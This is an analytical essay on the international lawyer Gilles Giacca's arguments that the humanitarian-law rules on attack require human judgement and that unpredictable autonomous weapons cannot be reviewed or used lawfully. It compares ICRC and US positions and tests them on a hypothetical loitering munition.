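# Gilles Giacca on human control and predictability under international humanitarian law

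## Who Giacca is and the law he works from

Gilles Giacca is an international lawyer who has worked on the law of weapons, first as a researcher at the University of Oxford and later as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva. In 2016 he argued that the rules on attacks in war require human judgement, which bears on autonomous weapons because they select and attack targets without human intervention. He also argued that a state cannot properly review or safely deploy a weapon whose behaviour it cannot foresee. Both arguments are based on international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

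Giacca worked on arms trade law before he turned to autonomous weapons. In 2013 the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which governs exports of conventional weapons. He was then co-ordinating an Oxford research programme on human rights for future generations and, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's *United Nations Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), co-wrote a legal briefing on the treaty. He had also represented Trial, a non-governmental organisation, at the treaty's negotiating conferences. In 2016 he published *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a commentary on each of its provisions, with Andrew Clapham, Stuart Casey-Maslen and Sarah Parker. Its author note lists him in the ICRC's Arms Unit. It is unclear whether he still works there, since the last firm evidence of his post is from 2016.

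Giacca's earlier and later work both concern forecasts about weapons. The Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade Treaty* explains that, before a state authorises an export under the treaty, it must assess whether the arms could contribute to serious violations of human rights law. The legal check on new weapons, which takes up most of Giacca's 2016 paper, is also a forecast that officials make before the weapons are used.

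Very little public work on autonomous weapons carries Giacca's name. In September 2016 he spoke on a panel about legal reviews of new weapons in Sanremo, Italy, and his paper fills nine pages of the proceedings, *Weapons and international rule of law* (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2022). The section on autonomous weapons takes up less than two of those pages, after longer passages on why states should review their weapons and how they might do so. An ICRC blog post about the session names him among the speakers (ICRC, 2016). No other article, lecture or interview of his on the subject from 2016 to 2026 has come to light, though as a legal adviser he may well have spoken at meetings that left no public record.

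### The ICRC and the weight of its lawyers' views

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a neutral and independent humanitarian organisation, not a court or a UN agency. It protects and assists victims of war and, according to its mission statement, tries to prevent suffering "by promoting and strengthening international humanitarian law". The Geneva Conventions give it specific tasks, such as visiting prisoners of war. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which states helped to adopt, make it responsible for spreading knowledge of the law and preparing its development. Its lawyers therefore write commentaries on the treaties, convene experts and draft guides for ministries. The ICRC describes its approach to new weapons as "effects-based", meaning it looks at a weapon's actual or foreseeable effects on people and raises legal or ethical concerns on that basis.

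None of this binds a state. States are bound by the treaties they have joined and by customary law, and they may interpret either differently from the ICRC. The ICRC's lawyers do have influence, and two speakers at the Sanremo round table illustrated its extent. Colonel Richard Batty, who reviewed weapons for the British Ministry of Defence, said his office kept the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews at hand, along with a textbook by his predecessor William Boothby that he regarded as "pretty much the bible". Blaise Cathcart, then Judge Advocate General of the Canadian Armed Forces, recalled an ICRC project of the late 1990s that sought an objective medical test for weapons causing unnecessary suffering. Canada rejected the project because it gave too little weight to military necessity, but Cathcart said Canada would still use its medical data.

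Giacca's job makes it easy to attribute the ICRC's views to him. The ICRC has issued many position papers and submissions on autonomous weapons without naming an individual author, and his own paper cites and relies on several ICRC documents. Unsigned documents are evidence of the ICRC's position, so Giacca's own views should be drawn from the paper he signed. A signed text also doesn't necessarily represent the ICRC's position. The ICRC's journal attaches a notice to its articles, including *The 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent* (2025), that the opinions are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect the ICRC's.

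The difference has practical consequences because the ICRC's position has changed since 2016, and it now wants a treaty. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. In November its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on governments to act without delay so that force stays under "meaningful human control". Giacca's paper doesn't call for a treaty. He urged states to carry out legal reviews, share their procedures, and keep talking under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. He may have come to agree with the ICRC's later position, but nothing under his name shows it.

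### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Giacca uses the ICRC's 2014 definition of an autonomous weapon system as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The critical functions are selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (using force to neutralise, damage or destroy it). A weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous in this sense, however simple its electronics. An armed drone that flies and lands by itself is not autonomous in this sense as long as a pilot chooses each target and orders each shot.

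The *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) explains that after a person switches on or launches the weapon, its sensors collect information from the surroundings. A match with a general "target profile", such as a certain heat signature or a certain shape and speed, triggers the strike. The user therefore decides to use the weapon but "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or precisely when and where the weapon will strike.

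Such weapons have existed for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which many navies mount on their warships, searches the sky with its own radar. Its computer calculates from an object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires without an operator's command. A land-based version has shot down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. Systems of this kind were on the agenda at the March 2016 expert meeting reported in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), which Giacca cites.

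Few lawyers worry about the Phalanx, a gun that shoots at missiles, when it is used over open sea. According to the ICRC (2026), the autonomous weapons already in use mostly attack things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising. The ICRC also sees those limits loosening as militaries widen the range of places and targets and bring artificial intelligence into targeting. Giacca's doubts concern weapons that are likely to encounter civilians or other protected people, so the Phalanx at sea is close to the easiest case for a defender of autonomy and a poor basis for judging harder ones.

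Machine learning complicates the hard cases further. In a conventional program, engineers write the rules, for example that an object above a given speed and on a given course counts as a threat. In machine learning, developers feed a system large numbers of examples, such as images labelled "tank" or "lorry", and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The system thus derives its rules from data, and even its developers may struggle to say what those rules are. Most systems stop changing once training ends. Some could go on adjusting themselves after activation, so a weapon in the field may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests. The *ICRC Position Paper* on artificial intelligence in armed conflict treats machine learning as one route to greater autonomy in weapons. Giacca doesn't mention machine learning in his paper,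 but writes more generally of weapons that become more complex or receive more freedom of action.

### The rules an attacker must follow

Giacca bases most of his argument on three duties in Additional Protocol I: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. These duties predate the debate on autonomous weapons by decades and do not refer to machines.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and says they "shall direct their operations only against military objectives". Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action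 and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Because of that last phrase, a target's status can change within the hour. A school is a civilian object. If a mortar crew sets up in the yard and starts firing, the building may become a military objective, and when the crew leaves it will normally stop being one. So an attacker has to know both what a thing is and how it is being used now. Under the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and that a place such as a school or a house is not being used for the enemy's military effort. Giacca adds that an attacker must also distinguish active combatants from those who are *hors de combat*, whom Article 41 protects. These are people who are out of the fight because they have surrendered, been captured or been wounded too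 badly to defend themselves.

Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition store, which is a military objective, beside a block of flats. Article 51 forbids the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, not on how things turned out. There is no fixed formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The same danger to the same flats might be excessive if the store holds a few crates of rifle rounds,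 but not if it supplies an offensive due to begin the next morning.

Article 57, on precautions, turns these two prohibitions into duties for the attacker. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a lawful one. Several states declared on joining the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking military considerations into account. They must also choose weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. Even after the order to fire, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it enjoys special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. For the ammunition store, the attacker might have to use a smaller bomb, strike when the flats are mostly empty, or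 call off the aircraft because a bus has just pulled up outside.

Giacca restates the three duties in nearly the treaty's own words, but as questions about whether a weapon would work in a way that respects them. A state has to answer these questions under Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no procedure, so each state designs its own.

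More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not, so their obligations depend heavily on customary law, the general practice that states accept as legally binding. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck, found that distinction, proportionality and the core of the rules on precautions are customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. The United States objected to the study's methods, but it too accepts that it must distinguish civilians from combatants and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The International Court of Justice called distinction one of the "cardinal principles" of IHL in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

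The duty in Article 36 to review new weapons has a less certain legal basis for states outside the Protocol. Giacca writes that it is unclear from the available evidence whether the duty is customary, and he notes that Boothby, whose textbook Batty praised, thinks it is. He sees a second possible basis in Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, under which states undertake to respect the law and to ensure respect for it. The argument is that a state can hardly do so if it has never checked whether its new weapons can be used lawfully, but Giacca calls this only "arguable". He argues more firmly, on practical grounds, that states outside the Protocol also have obligations in war, and that it is in their own interest to find out before a conflict whether a new weapon would let them meet those obligations. The United States already reviews its weapons without having joined the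 Protocol.

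## Why the rules on attack call for human judgement

Giacca makes his case for human judgement in two sentences of his Sanremo paper, just after his questions about the three duties. He gives the conclusion before the reasons. In logical order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The three rules require complex assessments that depend on context.
2. Those assessments are "inherently qualitative".
3. Assessments of that kind will continue to require "unique human reasoning and judgment".
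4. There are therefore "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons would respect the rules in places where they are likely to encounter protected people or objects.

Giacca expresses doubts but does not claim a breach, and his doubts concern only weapons that a state intends to use in such places. A state could still find a particular weapon lawful, because he thinks lawfulness depends on the weapon's characteristics and on all the circumstances in which the state intends and expects to use it. But wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected too, so his doubts may apply even on a battlefield without civilians.

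Few lawyers would dispute that the assessments depend on context, since a school can become a military objective and stop being one within an hour. Giacca doesn't defend the claim that the assessments are qualitative, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an unsigned position paper, supports it with examples. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base for personal gain keeps his protection from attack, but if he steals them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. Signs of surrender are also hard to interpret, since France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to negotiate.

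The weak point in Giacca's argument is the inference that a judgement must be human because it is qualitative. A radiologist can't write down a formula for a suspicious shadow on an X-ray, yet software can learn to find such shadows from examples. Giacca gives no reason why targeting should be different. Two different reasons could support the inference, and people who write about autonomous weapons often fail to distinguish them.

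### What machines can do and whom the law binds

The capability argument is that machines can't make these assessments well enough. Engineers could in principle refute it by demonstrating a machine that can. The addressee argument is that the rules bind people, so people have to make the assessments however good machines become. No test result could refute this argument, because it depends on how one reads the law.

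Giacca relies on the capability argument when he asks whether the weapon would "function in a way that respects" each duty. He says that where the weapon takes over the targeting functions, the legal review would require "a very high level of confidence" that it can carry them out lawfully. The answer to all of these questions could in principle be yes. Under the addressee argument, asking whether a weapon can weigh civilian harm would have little point, because being able to weigh it would not make the weapon the proper decision-maker.

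His remark that human judgement "will continue to be required" could be a forecast about technology or a statement of what the law demands, and he doesn't say which. Later in the paper, he lists human control among the "other debated questions" that legal reviews complement, which suggests that he wasn't trying to settle the matter there.

The ICRC has stated the addressee argument more openly, again in unsigned texts. The ICRC (2019) told the CCW's expert group that neither moral nor legal responsibility for decisions to use force can pass to a machine, and that commanders must make the assessments reasonably close in time to the strike. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC argues on legal grounds that states and armed groups are abstract entities that can apply the law only through people, and that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places some of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an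 attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but the people behind an attack must determine whether it is lawful. When the ICRC reissued the paper in March 2026, it added a summary saying that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

The idea predates both these texts and Giacca's paper. In its *Remarks to session on 'Possible challenges to IHL due to increasing degrees of autonomy'* (2015), the campaign group Article 36 told states that a machine's calculations are not equivalent to human deliberation, and that people must apply the rules to one attack at a time.

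The treaty supports part of this argument better than the rest. Article 57 clearly makes planners and commanders answerable for verifying targets, but it doesn't specify what instruments they must use or require a person to look at each target before each strike. A commander who relies on radar is still verifying targets. It is harder to say whether that is also true of a commander who relies on an autonomous weapon, and most of the objections depend on the answer.

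### A loitering munition over 100 square kilometres

An invented example shows where the two arguments differ. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. At noon a commander launches one, set to strike armoured vehicles anywhere in a 10-by-10-kilometre square during the next two hours. The square contains a main road and two villages. The munition's sensors compare the shape and heat of whatever they detect with a stored profile of enemy tanks, and after launch nobody chooses which tank it will hit.

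*Distinction.* At 12.40 the munition detects a tank. Tanks are military objectives by nature, so the commander has picked one of the safest types of target. But this crew has stopped, turned the gun to the rear and hung a white cloth from the hatch. If they are surrendering, anyone who can see this must not attack them, yet the tank still matches the munition's target profile.

According to the capability argument, the problem is that the munition can't recognise the surrender. The ICRC also makes this argument, pointing out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same in sensor data as one preparing to shoulder a weapon. Better sensors and software might fix that. According to the addressee argument, the problem is that no person has considered this crew at all. The commander made her decision at noon, when they were still fighting.

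*Proportionality.* Suppose instead that the munition finds a tank beside a bus with thirty passengers. Detecting the bus is a task for sensors, but deciding whether the harm would be excessive also requires judging what destroying this tank would achieve at this moment. The advantage may be great if the tank is leading an attack on a bridge that the commander's own troops are crossing, or close to nothing if its engine has failed and the battle has moved on. The munition's camera can't show which is the case, though headquarters may well know.

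Engineers could avoid the weighing by programming the munition never to strike within 200 metres of a civilian vehicle. It would then spare some tanks that an attacker could lawfully hit, but it would never have to decide what counts as excessive. This is a good answer to the capability argument, because a machine that can't weigh harm against advantage may still be able to follow a cautious rule. The rule works only as far as the munition can recognise a bus through smoke or under trees. The rule also fits the addressee argument fairly well, since a person chose the 200 metres.

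At 13.15 headquarters learns by telephone that several hundred villagers have started to walk out along the road where the tanks are standing. A strike that would have been acceptable at noon would now cause excessive harm, so under the rule on precautions the attacker must call it off. The munition's sensors have not yet picked up any sign of the villagers. An operator can recall the munition if there is a working radio link. If there is no link, or the enemy is jamming it, the commander can't stop the attack despite knowing that it should stop.

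The ICRC said in 2019 that using a weapon that doesn't let the user cancel an attack would "likely be unlawful" where circumstances requiring cancellation are reasonably likely to arise. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) says only that, depending on the circumstances, it "might be feasible" to monitor a weapon and stop it. The treaty requires only feasible precautions, so a commander might argue that recalling the munition wasn't feasible. The ICRC rejects that defence in its 2025 paper, saying that the rules may oblige the commander to use another available weapon if it would have let someone intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

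American policy addresses the same danger. The United States gave an example in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018): if a ceasefire is agreed after a commander has authorised a strike, an attack on the authorised target could count as "unintended". Pentagon policy therefore requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the period the commander intended, or else stop or ask a human operator before continuing. For the munition in the earlier example, that would rule out a strike at 14.30 but not one at 13.20, when the villagers are on the road.

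### The American objection

The United States denies that IHL requires a human to make a fresh determination about each target. In a 2017 paper, it argued that the law doesn't require a weapon to decide whether its target is a military objective or whether the expected harm is excessive. People must comply with the law by using weapons in a discriminate and proportionate way. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States added that IHL doesn't prohibit weapons that select and engage targets. It pointed to state practice, saying that navies and armies have used the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems for decades without legal controversy. It also argued that IHL may encourage such weapons where they are more precise than the alternatives.

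This is a fair criticism of how Giacca phrases his questions. If no rule requires the munition to weigh anything, he shouldn't begin by asking whether it would respect the duty to weigh. He can reply in part that a legal review still has to establish that somebody will do the weighing. If the commander can't do it after launch and the munition can't do it at all, the commander must have done enough of it beforehand.

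The rules on attack are hard to reconcile with the view of some academic lawyers that the law regulates results, and that it doesn't matter who or what makes the assessment. These lawyers go further than the US government and argue that the rules on precautions don't require human judgement in targeting. But proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects. A commander who fires without checking has broken the duty to verify even if, by luck, only soldiers die. And according to the same American paper of 2017, a mere malfunction is not a violation even when it kills civilians.

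The United States bases its case on the commander's legal duties as well as on results. Its 2018 paper says that the commander "must make the legal judgments required by IHL", which is close to what the ICRC says. In 2019 the CCW's expert group, which works by consensus, agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines", and that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully. So the major governments accept the starting point of the addressee argument, but they disagree about how specific the human judgement must be and how long before the strike a person may make it.

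That disagreement has held up the negotiations in Geneva. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, reports that the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation said existing IHL doesn't require fixed standards of control. The November 2026 talks ended in an agreement that CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls watered-down, after opposition from the United States, Russia and others.

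### Whether judgement at launch is enough

The United States would say that the commander using the loitering munition made the legal judgement at noon. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a US paper, describes a commander who activates a weapon without knowing which targets it will strike. She might switch on a system that shoots down incoming rockets, or lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. She can respect distinction if she intends to strike only military objectives and the weapon identifies them reliably enough, and proportionality if she judges that the risk of civilian casualties isn't excessive. She must still take feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring or a self-destruct mechanism.

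In its 2025 paper, the ICRC says that people using an autonomous weapon can only make their judgements before activation, because nobody intervenes afterwards. It therefore holds that the attack begins at activation, while the United States says that activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this. It then sets a much stricter test, under which the user must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful across the whole area and period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

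The two tests can lead to different decisions. Suppose the commander estimates a one in fifty chance that the munition will hit a tank with a bus beside it and kill thirty people. On the American approach, she could treat this as 0.6 expected deaths (30 divided by 50) and weigh it, along with the other risks, against the value of destroying a tank. On the ICRC's approach, the strike beside the bus is one of the possible strikes, and if it was reasonably foreseeable and would be excessive, she may not launch, however unlikely that strike is.

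Taken literally, the ICRC's test would count against ordinary weapons too. A bus can drive up while an artillery shell is in the air, and nobody thinks that makes all artillery unlawful. The ICRC's best reply is that a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute and the gunners know where it will land, whereas this munition has two hours and 100 square kilometres in which to strike. The ICRC said in 2019 that the risk of violations grows with the time between activation and strike and with the variability of the surroundings. The American examples are persuasive largely because they are narrow. Something that looks like a rocket in flight is almost certainly a rocket, and civilians are less likely to enter a marked minefield in a mountain pass than to use a road between two villages. The examples show that judgement at launch can be enough, but not that it would be enough for this munition.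 A careful commander applying the American test might also refuse to launch it with these settings, or might insist on a radio link.

### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

Another objection is that the assessments are indeed difficult, and that soldiers make them badly. The United States has leaned this way since its statement to the *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), where it treated the view that only humans can make complex battlefield judgements as one of several "technical challenges". In its 2018 paper, it said that a computer might perform some functions better than a person. In its 2019 paper, it emphasised the stress and chaos of combat and described a hypothetical system that mistakes civilian objects for military ones less often than a person would. In its 2024 submission, it added that advanced systems can give commanders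 time to wait and gather information before they have to strike.

The capability argument has a gap because Giacca doesn't compare machines with soldiers. Judging whether a machine performs well enough requires a standard, and the performance of a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier at night would be a low one. The ICRC itself says that some of these determinations are already complex for human decision-makers. But the American comparison is hypothetical and includes no measurements, and an average error rate could mislead. A munition might tell tanks from lorries far better than any soldier and still miss every surrender. A legal review would need separate figures for each task, measured in conditions like those of the planned use.

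Putting a person in charge of each decision doesn't guarantee judgement either. Mako and Al-Thani describe Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each one before authorising a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Lavender recommended targets and people approved them, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon in Giacca's sense. The case still counts against any version of the addressee argument that requires only a person's formal approval. The American paper of 2018 makes much the same point, that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little, if any, judgement.

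Progress in AI during 2025 and 2026 has weakened the capability argument, because it is no longer plausible that machines can't deal with context at all. General-purpose models can now describe a street scene, explain why a white flag is ambiguous and set out the considerations on both sides of a proportionality question. No system could do all of that when Giacca wrote. A narrower doubt remains about reliability in war. A processor small enough to fit inside a munition would have to recognise a surrender through smoke while an enemy was trying to jam or deceive it. Giacca asked for a very high level of confidence, which good performance in peacetime doesn't provide.

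This progress does not affect the addressee argument. A machine that recognised surrenders better than any soldier would still not be a combatant or a party to the conflict, and no court could hold it responsible. Better machines do affect how much a commander may leave to them. Under draft articles that the United States proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, the lawfulness of relying on an autonomous function may depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. The commander in the example might reasonably trust a well-tested munition to stay away from the bus, but she would still need someone at headquarters who could call it back when the villagers set out.

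## Why unpredictability is a legal problem

A commander can trust a well-tested munition to avoid a bus only if she can infer from the tests what it will do where and when she uses it. Writers on autonomous weapons often confuse three properties that matter here. Predictability is how well a user can foresee a weapon's behavior and effects in the circumstances of its use. Reliability is how consistently the weapon performs as intended. Explainability is how well anyone can say why the weapon did what it did.

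A weapon can lack reliability, predictability or explainability and still have the other two. Suppose test firings show that one in twenty shells from a batch won't explode because damp has got into the fuses. The shells are unreliable, but the gunners know the cause, can estimate how many duds to expect, and can count on a dud landing about where they aimed. An anti-vehicle mine may go off every time something heavy rolls over it, and any engineer can explain the fuse, but soldiers who lay it on a public road can't foresee whether it will destroy a tank or a bus. If a camera system has correctly identified one class of warship in thousands of trials, in the same waters where a navy plans to use it, the navy can predict what the system will do and rely on it, though no engineer can say which features of the image it responds to.

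As the mine shows, a weapon can be unpredictable without sophisticated software. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Cottier (2023) makes the same point about "deterministic" systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Users still don't know when and where these systems will strike, and civilians may have moved next to the target by then.

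### From legal review to a limit on autonomy

Giacca's argument about predictability starts from the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state has to judge a weapon before using it, and Giacca adds in his Sanremo paper that it can't do so without considering how it expects to use the weapon. For a rifle, the reviewer looks at its accuracy and the wounds it causes, and the soldier decides later whom to shoot. When a weapon selects its own targets, part of that later decision becomes part of what is reviewed, so the reviewer must consider proportionality and precautions in attack before anyone has deployed the weapon. The international lawyer Amoroso sees this as a new conceptual challenge, because the reviewer has to assess what the system can actually do as well as whether it is lawful in itself.

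This is why Giacca asks for "a very high level of confidence". To reach it, he argues, reviewers must fully understand the weapon's capabilities and foresee its effects, chiefly through testing. That may become harder as weapons grow more complex or are given more freedom of action, but predictability must still be "sufficiently high to allow an accurate legal review". A state that deploys a weapon with wholly or partly unpredictable effects creates a significant risk of breaking the law. If the risk is too high, Giacca argues, the state must either refrain from using the weapon or limit, or even remove, its autonomy.

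The second option leads to the idea of an "unlawfully autonomous" weapon, one that is unlawful only because of its autonomy. It may have an ordinary warhead and be very accurate. The same weapon might pass review if an operator had to approve each target, or if the state used it only in an empty stretch of desert. Belgium's reviews allow for such a result. According to the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, a Belgian defence ministry lawyer told the Sanremo session that a review finds a weapon prohibited, lawful, or lawful with restrictions. Giacca notes that militaries generally write such restrictions into their instructions, for instance by confining a weapon to a specific environment.

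Giacca's argument depends on an unstated assumption, evidently that doubt about whether a weapon can be used lawfully should count against it. A reviewer who can't foresee a weapon's effects hasn't shown that using it would be unlawful. Article 36 requires the state to make a determination but doesn't specify what to do when there is too little evidence to make one. The assumption is reasonable, since the state chose to build or buy the weapon and can keep testing it, but a government could reject it while accepting the rest of the argument.

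Not all military lawyers require the very high level of confidence that Giacca does. At the same round table Blaise Cathcart, Canada's senior military lawyer, said that his office used a civil standard of proof, which usually means more likely than not, rather than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. He was talking about unnecessary suffering, and he stressed that reviewers look at a weapon's normal intended use, not at "every possible scenario". Nobody at Sanremo proposed applying the civil standard to targeting, but a reviewer who did so could approve a weapon while thinking there was a 40 per cent chance that it couldn't tell lorries from tanks.

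### Missing test standards and missing reviews

Even a state that accepts Giacca's threshold would struggle to show that a weapon meets it. He notes that there are no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons and assessing the risks of using them. He also lists questions that remained open in 2016, such as how to test for malfunctions and cyber-attacks, and how much reliability and predictability is enough. Without common methods, one army might test a munition on a dry range at noon and another in a rainy town at dusk, and both could honestly report conflicting results.

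Most states appear not to review their weapons. Giacca told the Sanremo session that, of the 174 states then party to Additional Protocol I, between 15 and 20 were known to do so, or roughly one in ten. The count is loose, because his examples included the United States, which isn't a party. It also depends on what counts as a review procedure. Cathcart, for example, said that Canada fully complied with Article 36 but hadn't yet formalised its process. The figure is ten years old, and more states may have begun reviews since. In 2018, though, another ICRC legal adviser told a UN side event that few states had ever developed a review protocol, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018).

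Many other states rely on the manufacturer's tests or on a review by the country that sells the weapon. Giacca calls this "disputable", because states have different obligations and interpret even shared ones differently. For example, a buyer that has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions can't safely rely on a review by a seller that hasn't.

Critics have used the low numbers to question the whole approach. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision, told diplomats that only six states had outlined their review procedures in the talks on autonomous weapons. It reported that civil society organisations and a few governments doubted whether better national reviews were the best response. Giacca answers that patchy national implementation is a problem throughout international law, and that reviews and international talks reinforce each other. He also concedes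 that reviews "do not provide all the answers". His reply works as a defence of the duty to review, but it gives less reason to expect reviews to keep unpredictable weapons off the battlefield, since most states don't carry out reviews.

### What an attacker has to foresee

Unpredictability also causes trouble after the review, when someone has to decide on an attack. Giacca discussed this in an interview for the ICRC's *Why autonomous weapon systems matter in Africa* (2016). He said that the legal duties in an attack belong to the people who plan and order it, "not to a machine", and that compliance comes from how a person uses a weapon in a particular situation. Here he made the addressee argument under his own name, which he didn't do at Sanremo. He thought that using autonomous weapons lawfully could become a "formidable challenge" if armies gave them more complex tasks or sent them into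 more changeable surroundings. The same month, he spoke at the UN's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), on a panel about Article 36 and other legal challenges.

If a person has to apply the rules, she needs some idea of what her weapon will hit. Without it, she can't estimate the civilian harm that proportionality requires her to weigh, or choose a safer hour or a better warning as a precaution. Cottier writes that users must be able to limit or cancel a weapon's effects, and that they can do so only if they can reasonably foresee how it will react.

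Unpredictability can make an attack more dangerous, and it may also have criminal consequences. Cottier thinks a commander who knowingly activates a weapon whose effects she can't reasonably foresee may be liable for any resulting violation if the decision was reckless. In the interview, Giacca gave the clearer case of a commander who sends an anti-personnel weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants into a populated area. That commander knows what the weapon will do wrong, whereas one who uses an unpredictable weapon knows only that it might do something wrong. This can make a conviction harder to obtain, and Cottier reports doubts about whether commanders can understand complex programming well enough for a court to find the necessary intent.

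An autonomous weapon can be so unpredictable that it is unlawful no matter who uses it. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them or limit their effects as the rule against indiscriminate attacks requires. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC applies this prohibition to autonomous weapons whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain, and calls using one "tantamount to blind firing".

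A weapon that isn't covered by this prohibition can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. In one of the ICRC's examples, a user activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The same weapon might be lawful on a closed military airfield. In another example, the user doesn't know whether anything other than military vehicles could trigger a strike, and the ICRC regards that attack as indiscriminate too.

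It is hard to show that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, because the test concerns its normal or expected uses, and a state can define those narrowly. Cottier recalls that in 1996 the International Court of Justice didn't rule out that even a nuclear weapon could be used lawfully against a military target in a vast desert. If a nuclear weapon might have a lawful use, a government will easily find one for a munition that performs poorly only in towns. The rule on indiscriminate attacks is likely to matter more often in practice.

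### Machine learning

Giacca doesn't mention machine learning in the interview. His worry about complexity applies well to it, but it is the ICRC that extends the point in detail. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* refers to "inherent unpredictability" when machine learning is used in targeting, and its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* adds concerns about bias and explainability.

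One difficulty is opacity. The ICRC argues that if neither the reviewer nor the commander can tell how a system reaches its output, the commander can't direct it at a specific target or control its effects. This goes too far if it covers every opaque system. The navy with the camera system knows from thousands of trials what the system does in those waters, but has no reason to expect the same performance anywhere else. If engineers found that the system recognised the ships' hulls, the navy could be fairly confident about using it in another sea. If it responded to the colour of the local water, the test results would be worthless a few hundred miles away. Explanations are valuable in law mainly as evidence about predictability, and the ICRC's position would be stronger if it said so.

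A separate difficulty is that even a system engineers understand perfectly well may fail in battlefield conditions that its tests did not cover. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told the 2018 side event that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the range of conditions its makers planned for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. A learning system is similarly limited by its training examples, so one trained on photographs of clean tanks in summer may do badly with muddy tanks under snow. War makes this worse because the enemy partly controls the conditions. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

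The hardest case for a reviewer is a system that goes on learning after activation. Giacca, following the ICRC's guide to legal reviews, says that a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. For machine learning, the ICRC says that a change in how the system selects or attacks targets calls for a new review, even if software made the change. A munition that made such a change in flight would need a new review before it landed. No state could do that, so in practice the duty to review would require the state to freeze the software before launch.

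The ICRC is also wary of swarms, groups of weapons that react to one another and can behave in ways nobody programmed into any individual weapon. It says users could predict this behaviour only in terms of probabilities, and it doubts that a commander could foresee the effects well enough. This seems to ask too much, since gunners also predict where their shells will fall only in terms of probabilities. The test should be whether the commander has good grounds for the probabilities she uses.

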